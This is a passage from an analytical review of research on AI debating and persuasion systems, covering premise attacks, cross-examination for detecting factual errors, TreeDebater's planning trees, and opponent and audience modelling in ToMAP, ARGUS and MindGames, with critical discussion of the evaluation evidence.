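
- **Do the sales figures include shops that closed?** If they don't, the premise is in doubt. Total sales may still have risen, though, and pro can look for better figures.
- **Would cheaper buses raise sales as much?** If so, pro has to explain why the city should choose a ban. But the ban would still raise sales, which counts in its favour.
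- **How much did sales rise over the same years in similar cities that kept their cars?** If the answer is "just as much", the argument sinks. The figures no longer give any reason to think that a ban would raise sales here.

The last question is also the riskiest. If the answer is "hardly at all", con has given pro the comparison that pro's case was missing. Con should ask it only after seeing the figures, or if it has good reason to think pro has no answer. The benchmark doesn't measure this risk, because nobody answers the questions.

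### Writing the attack in one step or several

Once the con side has found a weak assumption, it has to write a rebuttal that targets it. One method is to have a model list the premises, choose one and write the rebuttal, with a separate prompt for each step. Ozaki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) compared this method with a single prompt containing all the instructions in *LLM DEBATE OPPONENT*, using 100 topics from a debating website.

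Debate experts helped define a critical premise as one that supports a key part of the case and that the speaker has not explained or supported very well. The definition includes the second condition because debaters usually defend their most central premises best. The ideal target is therefore fairly close to the core of the case but underexplained.

The experiment compared seven ways of prompting a model for a counterargument. Six came from three sets of instructions, each with a one-step and a multi-step version. The fullest set had the model list both stated and unstated premises, choose one using the definition, and attack it. Another supplied only the stated premises, and the most basic also left out the definition. The seventh method only asked for a counterargument. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the replies, and GPT-4o also compared them.

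| Instructions | How often the one-step reply was stronger overall |
|---|---|
| Stated and unstated premises, with the definition | 65.4% |
| Stated premises, with the definition | 56.1% |
| Stated premises only | 49.5% |

One-step prompting therefore won with the two more detailed sets of instructions and tied with the most basic.

Ozaki and colleagues argue that errors carry over between the steps of a multi-step prompt. If the model invents a premise while listing the opponent's premises, it may then choose that premise and rebut something the opponent never assumed. They also argue that choosing a premise is hard, and that a multi-step prompt forces the model to commit to its choice. In an earlier study by the same group, experts agreed with 79% of the targets GPT-4 picked as worth attacking, compared with 62% for a simple baseline.

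The third reason is that a reply written in steps can miss the point of the motion. In a debate on whether feminism is necessary, the affirmative case cites domestic violence, falling conviction rates for rape, and a statistic that American women earn 77 cents for every dollar men earn. The multi-step reply disputes only the pay statistic, so even if it is right, most of the case goes unanswered. The reply to the plain request addresses the whole case, though thinly, by saying that society is already addressing these problems.

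Ozaki and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. A simpler explanation may be that judges prefer replies that give more reasons. Human experts found several reasons in 87% of the plain replies, compared with between 47% and 74% of the multi-step replies.

It is also unclear how much the search for unstated premises helped. Among the one-step methods, GPT-4o ranked replies written with the fullest instructions near the top 65% of the time, compared with 53% for replies to the plain request. Human experts compared only the multi-step replies with the plain ones, and they preferred the plain ones. The evidence that looking for unstated premises improves a rebuttal therefore comes only from GPT-4o, which had also written a third of the replies.

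### Cross-examination

In cross-examination, unlike in any of the work above, the other side answers the questions. The questioner uses the answers, hoping that two of them will conflict.

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) adapted courtroom cross-examination to catch factual errors. One model, the examinee, makes a claim. A second model, the examiner, asks questions about it and can follow up for up to five rounds before judging whether the claim is correct. The same model can play both parts with different prompts.

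In the paper's example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. It answers Hymenaeus when asked who the god of marriage is, but calls Hera the goddess of marriage when asked about her. The examiner rules the original claim incorrect, although it might only be loosely worded.

The method worked well for its time. When ChatGPT played both roles on one set of trivia questions, with a majority vote over three examinations, the examiner caught 84% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it rejected were false. Just asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught 36% of the false claims.

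Cohen and colleagues attribute much of the method's success to the follow-up questions. Without them, GPT-3's score on another dataset fell from 78.0 to 68.3, on a measure that combines the share of false claims caught with the share of rejections that were right. But the 78.0 came from a vote over three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. If the version without follow-ups also used a single examination, nearly all of the drop came from removing the vote.

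An examiner that makes up its questions freely also has to decide afterwards whether the answers conflict. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes this easier by fixing the expected answer in advance. The program it describes examines a model's answer to a question and the model's explanation for that answer.

Suppose a language model is told that, at a charity dinner, a Jewish guest was donating items for auction and a Sikh guest was handing out flyers. When asked who was giving, the model explains that the Jewish guest was giving items and the Sikh guest was giving information, but then answers "the Sikh person".

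1. It extracts short facts from the question and the explanation, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. One fact is that the Jewish guest was donating items, and another is that donating items is giving items.
2. It looks for facts that fit together. Here the object of the first is the subject of the second.
3. It turns the pair into a yes-or-no question: does the fact that the Jewish guest was donating items imply that they were giving items?
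4. It records the answer that would be consistent with the explanation, which is yes.
5. It puts the question to the model. If the model answers no, it has contradicted its explanation.

The program also generates the question "Is donating items giving?" This time the expected answer is no, because the model did not choose the Jewish guest. If the model gives the same answer to both questions, it contradicts either its explanation or its choice.

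Human raters gave full marks to 45.0% of the best version's questions (about 18 of 40), compared with 38.3% (about 23 of 60) for the best method that used a language model alone. To get full marks, a question had to be able to reveal a contradiction and come with the right expected answer. The samples are small, and all the questions concern the same 20 explanations. Villa and colleagues measured the quality of the questions, not how many contradictions they exposed.

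### What a contradiction proves

Suppose con cross-examines pro about the car ban and gets it to accept three statements.

1. The bans caused the rise in sales.
2. Similar cities that kept their cars show what would have happened without the bans.
3. Sales rose just as fast in those cities.

These three statements can't all be true. If the second and third are true, sales would have risen just as fast without the bans, so the bans did not cause the rise. But this shows only that at least one of the three is false. Pro can give up the third by saying that it misremembered the figures, or the second by saying that the other cities had a tourist boom. To make the judge reject the first statement, con needs separate evidence for the other two, such as sales records and visitor numbers.

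*LM vs LM* treats a conflict as a sign that the original claim is false. This is often right, but the false statement can also be one of the later answers. In the 96 examinations that Cohen and colleagues read closely, the examinee had answered at least one question wrongly in 45% of the cases where the examiner rejected a true claim. Questioning can also make a model abandon a true belief, so a contradiction may result from pressure rather than an error in the original claim.

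Consistency also doesn't show that a claim is true. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one wrong answer, and the wrong answers tended to fit the claim. For example, one examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. When questioned, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each corner, which is consistent and accurately describes a cube.

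## Reconstructing the opponent's case and choosing what to attack

An opponent can contradict itself without anyone asking it a question. Suppose pro opens the car-ban debate by saying that sales will rise because shoppers will have the streets almost to themselves. Con objects that many patients drive to the hospital in the centre. Pro replies that anyone with a good reason to drive can get a permit, and that most of today's drivers will qualify. Both of pro's claims sound reasonable, but if most drivers keep driving, shoppers won't have the streets almost to themselves.

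To find the contradiction, con has to combine two speeches by pro, one from before con's objection and one from after it, so a program that checks one passage at a time would miss it.

Pro's case also changes during the debate. Pro may have already answered one of con's attacks, so repeating it would waste time. Pro may also have conceded a point or stopped mentioning it. The case may come from several speakers. At the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), two teams argue each side, and the team that speaks later must add arguments that differ from its partners' but are consistent with them. Speeches last seven minutes, and WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) requires judges to ignore anything said after 7 minutes and 15 seconds. Con therefore has to work out pro's whole case and then decide which parts are worth attacking in the time it has.

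### Turning speeches into a chain of reasoning

*R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a debating system that uses three prompts to a language model to reconstruct everything the opponent has said so far as one chain of reasoning.

1. **Translate.** The model converts the main claims in each speech into short formulas, such as Cause(A, B) or Supports(A, B), and leaves out the rhetoric.
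2. **Connect.** Working from the formulas, the model writes a neutral account of the opponent's reasoning and marks where claims support each other or conflict.
3. **Criticise.** Working from that account, the model lists contradictions, unsupported assumptions, circular reasoning and overgeneralisations. Each entry is one to three sentences long, and the model may not add new evidence.

The list of flaws then goes into the prompt for the rebuttal. In the car-ban debate, the formulas might include Cause(EmptyStreets, HigherSales) and Allows(Permits, MostDrivers). The account would put these claims side by side, giving the model a good chance of detecting that they conflict.

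The formulas look like logic, but unlike in Feng and Hunter's method, no solver checks them. A language model does all three steps, so a misreading in one can carry over to the next.

In one example, the motion is whether society should encourage Generation Z to "rectify" workplace culture. Con argues that questioning existing systems will only cause disorder, that authority and discipline guarantee efficiency, and that isolated incidents don't justify overturning the whole system. R-Debater, arguing for pro, labels the step from questioning to disorder a false dichotomy and says con has confused constructive questioning with destructive disorder. It then retrieves a case in which employee feedback at the Chinese technology company Meituan improved culture and productivity, and argues that companies can adapt through criticism without overthrowing everything.

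The label is loose because, although con does offer a false choice between leaving the system alone and overturning it, the step from questioning to disorder is a doubtful claim about cause and effect. The explanation is still good enough to build a rebuttal on. Li and colleagues contrast this rebuttal with one from a simpler system that found no flaw in con's speech. But the simpler system was arguing for con, so it had no reason to look for flaws in that speech.

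A longer example shows how the steps can go wrong. In a debate about whether globalisation has sped up or slowed since the pandemic, con argues over two speeches that it has slowed, citing lockdowns, a 38% fall in foreign direct investment, and government plans to bring factories home. R-Debater lists six flaws, at least two of which would make good rebuttals. One is that con treats a short shock as a long-term trend. Another is that con assumes bringing critical industries home means a general retreat from trade, although trade in everything else could keep growing.

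Another complaint on the list, that con ignores differences between regions such as the growth in China's trade, is mostly unfair. Con had said that China's trade grew because China controlled the virus, while trade fell in the UK, Europe and India. The formulas from the first step include this contrast, but the account written in the second step keeps China and leaves out the falls in trade elsewhere, so they were missing when the model looked for flaws. If pro had used this complaint in a speech, con could have answered by repeating its earlier point. Ozaki and colleagues gave the same kind of error as a reason why writing a rebuttal in several steps can backfire.

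### Are the flaws real?

Li and colleagues tested how much each part of R-Debater contributes by removing the parts one at a time and scoring the resulting speeches with InspireScore, an automatic scoring system. Without the component that finds flaws, the logic score fell from 0.954 to 0.875. The score for clarity and appeal fell further, from 0.841 to 0.735, although Li and colleagues say that the drop was largest for logic. The component also summarises the opponent's case, so some of the loss may come from the missing summary. Removing the argumentation schemes lowered the logic score much more, to 0.683.

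The logic score rates R-Debater's own speech on whether it reasons validly, avoids contradictions and sticks to its side. A speech could therefore attack a mistake that the opponent never made and still score close to 1. Even GPT-4o, with a plain prompt and no separate search for flaws, scored 0.940.

Twenty members of a university debating association compared speeches from four systems and chose R-Debater's 76.32% of the time. They chose those of Agent4Debate, the multi-agent system from *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, 15.79% of the time. These percentages would fit 29 and 6 out of 38 choices, so the sample was probably small. Access to past debates doesn't explain the preference by itself, because nobody chose the speeches of a simpler system that also retrieved material. But the debaters were choosing the best speech overall, so they may have preferred R-Debater's speeches for their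 structure or examples rather than for how they attacked the opponent's case.

Li and colleagues had experts check two other components. One labels the argumentation schemes in past debates, and its labels agreed fairly well with the experts' (0.72, where 1 is perfect). The other rates how well speakers used those schemes, and its ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.64. The experts did not check the lists of flaws, so we don't know how many of the flaws are real.

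### Finding where the sides disagree

There is better evidence that models can work out what a debate is about. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *Conch*, a tool for debaters and coaches to study finished debates. It looks for clash points, which are the fundamental disagreements between the sides, and for the smaller disagreements that follow from them. A debater needs the same information, though Conch itself does not debate.

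GPT-4 first divides the transcript into short passages, each containing an argument. OpenAI's o1 then reads the whole debate and lists the clash points, the disagreements under each one, and each side's view. It assigns each item to the passages where speakers discuss it, then links related passages so that a user can follow one disagreement from the first speech to the last.

Three people with more than five years of debating experience checked the assignments and found 92.7% correct, with close agreement among them (0.95, where 1 is perfect). The check covered only three debates, each about 10,000 to 12,000 words long, and the 92.7% figure doesn't reflect missed assignments. A model can also sort a passage correctly without being able to tell whether the argument in it is any good.

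In one debate, about whether students should put employment prospects first when choosing a university subject, the captain of a debating team used Conch to trace a disagreement over how students should decide. This exposed a flaw in the con side's case. The con side began by saying that students should first reflect on what they want to learn, but later argued for putting ideals above everything else, and the pro side attacked it for changing its position.

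The model had gathered the relevant passages, but the human captain then noticed another flaw. Reflecting on yourself isn't a reason to ignore employment prospects, because a student who cares most about money would reflect and choose the subject with the best-paid jobs. The con side's opening advice therefore fitted the pro side's case just as well.

A map of the disagreements can also show that two sides are arguing past each other. In a debate about housing, one side argued that it should be a guaranteed right, while the other argued that it already was. Another expert saw from Conch's diagram that the two sides rarely engaged with each other, and traced this to their different readings of the motion. A debater who misses such a difference could write a strong rebuttal to a claim the opponent has not made.

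Conch also saves people time. Chen and colleagues had three groups, totalling 27 debaters and coaches, analyse a 66-minute debate using Conch, the video or a transcript. The Conch group took 51 minutes on average, compared with 76 for the video group and 94 for the transcript group. Everyone completed the tasks, but Chen and colleagues did not report whether the Conch group's analyses were better.

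### Looking ahead to the reply

A debater who has accurately mapped the opponent's case still has to choose which part to attack. An attack may look strong until the opponent answers it. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces TreeDebater, a system designed to take that answer into account. Its debates allow four minutes for each opening and rebuttal and two minutes for each closing.

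Before the debate, TreeDebater generates several claims it could make. For each claim, a language model writes possible counterarguments, then replies to those counterarguments, and so on. These form a rehearsal tree, with the claim at the top and the two sides alternating below it. TreeDebater also builds trees for claims the opponent might make, which it can use to prepare attacks.

Every argument in the tree gets a starting score. The top claim is scored on how strongly it supports its side, and a counterargument to that claim is scored on how strongly it attacks it. The score for an argument further down is the average of how strongly it attacks the argument directly above it and how strongly it supports the argument two levels up, which belongs to its own side.

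TreeDebater then adjusts the scores for what could happen next:

fₖ(x) = f₀(x) − γ · max fₖ₋₁(child)

Here x is an argument and f₀(x) is its starting score. Its children are the replies the other side could make, and k is the number of further moves to consider. The formula multiplies the strongest reply's score by γ and subtracts the result from f₀(x). It assumes that the opponent will choose its best reply, as a chess program does. But debaters sometimes don't reply, so γ reduces the weight of later moves.

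Suppose pro claims that the city should ban cars because sales would rise, and this claim starts with a score of 0.8. Con has two possible attacks, and γ is 0.5. All scores here are invented.

| Con's attack | Starting score | Pro's best reply | Score after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Many patients have to drive to the hospital | 0.6 | Patients can have permits (0.6) | 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
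| B. Sales rose just as fast in cities that kept their cars | 0.5 | Those cities may have had tourist booms (0.1) | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 |

Attack B, the comparison with other cities, is a greater threat to pro than the hospital attack. The hospital attack looks more dangerous at first, but pro has a good answer to it and hardly any answer to B. Pro's claim is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.575.

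The best attack can change near the end of the debate. If pro has no chance to reply, con should choose the hospital attack, which lowers the value of pro's claim to 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50. TreeDebater allows for this by setting k according to how many speeches remain. When pro gives its opening, TreeDebater looks three moves ahead, to con's opening, pro's rebuttal and con's rebuttal. It does not count the closings, because the debaters only sum up in them.

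### What the scores leave out

The starting scores come from two small language models that Wang and colleagues trained on data from Kialo, the argument-mapping website. People there had rated each argument's impact on the one above it as high, medium or low. The trained models predicted the right category 67% of the time for support and 72% for attacks.

Errors this common could easily change the choice of attack. If the reply about tourist booms had scored 0.4 instead of 0.1, attack B would have tied with the hospital attack at 0.30.

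The ratings also measure how much impact people thought an argument had, so a misleading statistic or a reply that dodges the point can score high if it impresses Kialo users. TreeDebater therefore looks for attacks that are likely to seem strong after the opponent has answered, whether or not they refute anything.

The formula also counts only the strongest reply. A claim with one strong reply gets the same score as a claim with five equally strong replies, although the opponent could use several of them in one speech.

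TreeDebater can also miss contradictions between different parts of a case, because it scores a reply only against the argument it answers and the earlier argument it supports. Pro's permit reply, for example, answers the hospital attack but contradicts the promise that shoppers will have the streets almost to themselves. If pro made that promise in a different argument, the reply can keep its high score even though it damages pro's case. Con might then do well to open with the hospital attack, because pro's best answer would expose it to a stronger attack.

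Finally, the tree contains only the replies that a language model generated in advance. Wang and colleagues found that more than half of the possible moves in actual debates matched something in the trees. The claims a debater proposed often appeared in the trees for the opposite side, so an opponent could probably prepare for them as attacks on its own case.

### Keeping track of live claims

During the debate, TreeDebater keeps notes much as human debaters do, using two "debate flow trees", one for its own claims and one for the opponent's. After each speech, the program adds any new claims and attaches each attack to the claim it targets. It also counts how often the debaters have returned to each claim.

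TreeDebater uses this record to list its possible moves. It can propose a new claim, reinforce an old one, attack one of the opponent's claims, or answer an attack on its own. For each move, it looks in the rehearsal trees for prepared arguments and their scores. It then groups the moves into areas of dispute and marks each area as high, medium or low in importance. A language model uses the formula's results to help choose which areas the speech will cover, and divides about 520 words among them. Its prompt allows it to ignore less important points.

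The record marks a claim as "attacked" as soon as the other side attacks it, even if the attack was hopeless, so it does not show whether the attack worked. Con would still need to judge whether the comparison with other cities had refuted pro's sales claim.

TreeDebater's moves are also fairly broad, since "attack this claim" doesn't specify what is wrong with the claim. The system in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) requires each challenger to state whether it is undermining a premise, rebutting a conclusion or undercutting an inference, and then choose a strategy from a list. One strategy is to show that a claim the opponent presents as strong depends on weaker ones. Another is to press the opponent on something it has admitted it doesn't know. Both suit a long case, where a confident conclusion and the weak evidence behind it may be several speeches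 apart.

### Did planning make the rebuttals better?

Wang and colleagues compared TreeDebater with Agent4Debate in two evaluations, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The listeners were people in the United States recruited online.

In one evaluation, listeners heard a debate up to a certain point and then two versions of the next speech, one from TreeDebater and one from Agent4Debate. This is the fairer test of a single speech, because both systems respond to the same debate. With Gemini, listeners preferred TreeDebater's version in 27 of 60 comparisons and Agent4Debate's in 17, with 16 ties. With DeepSeek, they preferred TreeDebater's in 33 of 66 and Agent4Debate's in 13, with 20 ties.

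The results for rebuttals alone are mixed. With Gemini, TreeDebater won 4 rebuttals, lost 6 and tied 9, so its overall lead came entirely from openings and closings. With DeepSeek, it won 12, lost 5 and tied 5. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would occur by chance about one time in seven.

In the other evaluation, listeners heard complete debates and rated each stage from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. They also gave their opinion on the motion before and after the debate, and the winner was the side that opinion shifted toward. The sample was again small, with four motions for Gemini and seven for DeepSeek. The systems debated each motion twice, swapping sides, and three people rated each debate.

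| | Gemini: TreeDebater | Gemini: Agent4Debate | DeepSeek: TreeDebater | DeepSeek: Agent4Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 3.60 | 2.96 | 3.87 | 3.73 |
| Rebuttal | 3.58 | 2.92 | 3.71 | 3.81 |
| Closing | 3.54 | 2.98 | 3.38 | 3.57 |
| Wins by change of opinion | 46% | 13% | 40% | 30% |

With DeepSeek, TreeDebater won more debates than Agent4Debate even though its rebuttals and closings scored slightly lower. The 0.10 gap in rebuttal scores is too small to show that TreeDebater's rebuttals were worse, but it doesn't suggest that planning improved them either. With Gemini, TreeDebater's rebuttals scored much higher than Agent4Debate's, but so did its openings. Wang and colleagues suggest that Agent4Debate's weak openings made listeners more critical of its later speeches.

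Listeners' own views also mattered. On four of the seven DeepSeek motions, the same side won whichever system argued for it.

Agent4Debate was also at a disadvantage because its speeches often ran over time, and Wang and colleagues cut the end off any speech that exceeded the limit. TreeDebater avoids this by converting each draft to audio, measuring its length, and revising it until it fits. Only 13.5% of Agent4Debate's closings with Gemini and 5.8% of those with DeepSeek fit the limit, so listeners often heard a closing without its final sentences. Agent4Debate's rebuttals with DeepSeek fit 94.2% of the time, so the cuts can't have affected them much, but the two evaluations still disagree about which system's rebuttals were better.

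It is hard to credit any of the gains to the trees in particular, because TreeDebater also revises its speeches using feedback from a simulated audience, which Agent4Debate lacks. Wang and colleagues tested versions without the trees, but they looked only at what kinds of moves those versions made and did not have listeners rate them.

### Why experts leave some points unattacked

Wang and colleagues also compared the moves in TreeDebater's rebuttals with those of expert human debaters. The experts reminded the audience of their own earlier claims and tried to bring the debate back to those claims, rather than answering every point in the opponent's last speech. TreeDebater's mix of moves was closer to the experts' than that of Agent4Debate, which spent most of its rebuttals on whatever the opponent had just said.

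The obvious reason to be selective is that time is limited. If pro has made eight points and con has 520 words, con can use only 65 words on each, which is hardly enough to say what is wrong with a point and why it matters. The Law Society of Scotland's *Rebuttal*, a guide for debaters, recommends spending time on major arguments rather than minor ones. In DebateDrills' *The Rebuttal Speech*, coaches similarly tell debaters who are defending their own case to rebuild only part of it instead of answering every response.

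Con may also be able to answer several points at once. Suppose pro argues that a car ban would raise sales, that shops would then hire more staff, and that the city would collect more tax from them. If con shows that sales rose just as fast in places without a ban, all three arguments lose their support.

Some of an opponent's mistakes aren't worth correcting. If the pro side gives the wrong year for another city's ban, correcting it doesn't weaken the argument, and too many corrections can put listeners off. One listener gave a TreeDebater rebuttal 2 out of 5 for "picking apart every detail of the other side's argument", and gave Agent4Debate's version a 3.

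An attack can also backfire, as a risky question can. If con raises the hospital with no follow-up ready, pro can explain the permits and look well prepared. Conch's list of debating strategies includes "refutation through ignoring", although ignoring an argument doesn't refute it in the sense used here.

*GRASP*, a 2026 paper on ranking arguments, maps the attacks in four debates, using GPT-5.2 to judge how strongly each argument attacks the others. In some of the maps, the strong attacks fall on a few arguments, while in others they are spread more evenly. The maps don't show whether concentrating attacks or spreading them is more likely to win a debate.

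Evidence from human debates suggests that selectivity has limits. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) studied 108 public debates in which the audience voted before and after. The researchers tracked words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side then picked up. Winners picked up more of their opponents' new points than losers did. In the 50 examples the researchers read, speakers challenged the point in 26 and supported it in 7. The rest were unclear or weren't really about the same point.

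Winners also moved further away from the main points both sides had made in their openings, though this evidence was weaker. This seems to conflict with the expert strategy of returning to one's own claims, but the two may be compatible, because the method counts words and a speaker can defend an old claim in new ones. The results are also only correlations. A team with a better case may find it easier to address its opponents' points, and would probably have won anyway.

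How much a debater can safely ignore also depends on who is judging. The Debaters Association of Victoria tells debaters to deal with all the major points, because a listener may find an unanswered one convincing. In some American formats, according to the coaching site DebateUS, the other side automatically wins any argument that a debater fails to answer. DebateUS also says it is worse to drop an offensive argument, which gives the judge a reason to vote for the other side, than a defensive one, which only weakens the debater's own case.

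Systems built for those formats therefore try to answer everything the opponent argues. Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) designed the debater in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* to answer every argument in the preceding speech, using a transcript of the whole debate. Under such rules, con should answer even pro's weakest point in a sentence and save most of its time for the sales figures.

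## Inferring what the opponent believes and intends

Con's best attack on the car ban depends on what pro knows and is planning. TreeDebater's rehearsal trees contain replies that anyone on pro's side might make. An opponent model instead estimates what this particular opponent believes, wants and will say next.

Suppose pro has brought up shopkeepers in every speech but given traffic only half a sentence. Con might infer that pro is sure of its sales figures, unsure about traffic, and keen to keep the judge thinking about shops. Con could then ask about traffic, expecting pro to answer with another sales figure, and point out the change of subject. But this is guesswork, and pro may be saving an excellent answer on traffic for the rebuttal.

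Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and desires "theory of mind". Most of the systems described here apply it to the person they are trying to persuade. A competitive debater has to persuade the judge rather than the opponent, who will never concede the motion, so it needs separate estimates of what the judge will accept and how the opponent will reply.

### Predicting objections

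In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) trained small language models to persuade with the help of an opponent model. The persuader and a second model, the persuadee, each take three turns discussing a claim that the persuadee initially opposes. Before each of its turns, the persuader receives two kinds of prediction.

- **Objections.** The persuader model lists reasons somebody might have for holding the opposite view, and uses three of them.
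- **Agreement.** A separate classifier reads the conversation so far and estimates how strongly the persuadee agrees with each objection.

In one example, the persuader argues that the American vice presidency has significant costs. Its prompt lists three things the persuadee may believe: that the vice president takes over if the president dies (predicted agreement 7 out of 8), breaks ties in the Senate (4 out of 8), and represents the country at ceremonies and in diplomacy (8 out of 8). The persuader could attack the point about the Senate, where the persuadee seems undecided. The prompt doesn't include an instruction to do this, so the persuader has to learn how to use the scores through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward.

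The reward depends on how far the persuadee moves. After each exchange, the persuadee rates its agreement with the claim and with the opposite claim, each from 0 to 4. Han and colleagues use both ratings because language models sometimes agree with a claim and also with its opposite. They combine the ratings into a score between 0 and 1:

S = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8

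The reward is the change in S divided by the largest change possible in that direction. Moving the persuadee from 0.25 to 0.50 earns 0.33 because it covers a third of the remaining distance, while moving it from 0.75 to 1 earns 1. Smaller terms in the reward discourage repetition and long speeches, but no term depends on whether the argument is sound.

The table shows the average shift in agreement, in percentage points, across three persuadees and three sets of topics.

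| Persuader | Based on Qwen2.5 3B | Based on Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 11.76 | 12.37 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.60 | 21.76 |
| Reinforcement learning with the opponent model | 17.48 | 24.35 |

The opponent model therefore added about three points. Reinforcement learning alone was enough to beat GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, which scored 12.54. The opponent model helped in 13 of the 18 combinations of persuader, persuadee and topic set, but the Qwen persuader did worse with the opponent model against Llama 3.1 on all three sets of topics.

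A persuader can also score well without refuting anything. In one shortened transcript, the persuader argues that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment. The persuadee objects that moderate increases have not consistently led to job losses. The persuader replies that low-wage industries are fragile, which doesn't address that evidence, but the persuadee ends up 37.5 points closer to agreeing.

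### Does the opponent model have to be accurate?

Han and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately, with Qwen2.5 7B as the persuadee. Adding the predictions to the prompt of an untrained Qwen persuader made no real difference (8.18 points, against 8.44 without them). After training, however, the persuader scored 19.19 with the predictions and 14.47 when the researchers removed them. The gain seems to have come from the agreement scores, since a persuader trained with the objections but no agreement scores averaged only 11.86, less than the 14.70 from reinforcement learning alone.

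The classifier chose the right one of five agreement levels 59.6% of the time, compared with 39.7% for GPT-4o. When Han and colleagues replaced its estimates with the persuadee's actual answers, the result rose only to 19.42, which they take as a sign that the classifier is reliable. But it was wrong about 40% of the time, so perhaps the persuader needs only a rough idea of what the other side thinks. Training the persuader with random scores would help show how much the classifier's accuracy matters.

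*BEDA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a random control of this kind in a different setting, a game in which a keeper tries to trick a burglar into opening the wrong container. A small trained model estimates which facts about the scene are true and which of them the burglar knows. The keeper may use a fact only if the estimated probabilities that it is true and that the burglar doesn't know it are both at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small margin for error. A language model then builds a message around that fact.

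With GPT-4.1 nano as the keeper, the trick worked 52.7% of the time without estimates, 59.3% with random ones and 73.3% with the trained model's. The trained estimates beat the random ones for all seven language models tested, by between 4.8 and 14.0 points, so accuracy clearly helped here. But the researchers gave the system a list of every fact the burglar might know, and con has no such list for pro.

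### Planning for an imagined audience

ToMAP revises its estimates as the conversation goes on. *ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) instead has a language model describe the audience once, before planning or writing anything. The description lists positions the audience probably holds, the belief or motive behind each, the audience's values, and ways to reconcile the argument with those values. A planner then divides the argument into subtopics and decides which objection each should answer and whether it should rely mainly on logic, emotion, credibility or evidence.

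In Hu's example, the system has to argue that autonomous cars have safety algorithms. It predicts that a sceptic will dismiss "safety algorithm" as a marketing phrase that overstates the protection, so it first defines the phrase as software that detects danger and reduces harm, then cites features such as automatic emergency braking. This order is sensible and makes the claim easy to prove, but to answer the worry about overstatement, the argument would also need evidence of how well the software works.

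Hu had GPT-5.4 play a sceptical reader and rate from 1 to 10 how far each argument changed the reader's mind. With GPT-5 mini as the writer, ARGUS averaged 7.75, compared with 7.55 for the best of four simpler methods. The lead was larger with the other two writers tested. Three people who ranked arguments on 30 topics also ranked ARGUS highest on average. The audience model contributed to ARGUS's performance, but removing the planner or the final round of revision hurt performance more than removing the audience model. Hu acknowledges that the system's model of the audience is plausible but unverified.

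*Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026) presents RebuttalAgent, a system that answers reviewers' criticism of scientific papers. It has more information about its opponent than ARGUS does, because the reviewer has already written a review. RebuttalAgent uses the review to infer the reviewer's overall stance, attitude, main concern and expertise. It then classifies the comment it has to answer, writes a strategy and writes the reply. The inferred profile could help it decide, for example, whether to concede a small point to a mostly friendly reviewer.

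A scoring model that He and colleagues trained gave RebuttalAgent 9.42 out of 10, and 9.04 without the reviewer profile. Experienced reviewers who didn't know which system had written each reply gave RebuttalAgent 9.57, compared with 9.26 for OpenAI's o3. These scores measure the quality of the replies. The researchers did not ask the original reviewers whether the system had identified their concerns, so a reply could score well even if the profile used to write it was wrong.

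### Finding out by asking

A debater who can question an opponent can ask what the opponent believes instead of guessing. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this. In its game, MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. The target is a scripted program, so the experimenters know exactly what it believes and values.

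Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target prefers C and dislikes fast AI development. The persuader can win by revealing that A would slow development and C would speed it up. If the persuader reveals everything it knows, the target discovers that another proposal, B, suits it even better and chooses that. The persuader cannot lie, so it has to work out which facts to reveal.

In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and wants. In the hidden condition, it has to ask the target, who answers honestly but doesn't volunteer information.

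People won 29% of games when what the target knew and valued was hidden and 22% when it was revealed, so the extra information didn't help them. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of revealed games but did not do significantly better than the 10% chance baseline in hidden ones. It tended to share facts before asking questions, revealing 2.3 facts on average in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. None of the models tested asked about everything the target knew and valued in more than 23% of games, while people did so in about 40%.

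Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a causal model of other minds that language models lack. But in a modified version of the game, where o1-preview had to choose on every turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80% of hidden games, though the researchers ran only 20. It could evidently use the answers once it had them. Hinting to the model that it might want to ask questions didn't help.

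The same group then tested o3 in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). They also replaced the scripted target with people, who either played a role with assigned values or acted on their own. The table shows how often the persuader won.

| Target | Condition | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
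| Scripted program | Revealed | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 35% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| Person with their own values | Revealed | 54% | 94% |

o3 failed against the program when it had to ask, but it was at least as good as people at persuading people. Its leads in the hidden condition are small enough to be chance, and the 94% comes from only 18 games. When the targets had assigned values and the information was hidden, o3 asked about their knowledge or values just 0.4 times per game. By the researchers' calculation, what it revealed in those games would have won over the scripted program only 2% of the time.

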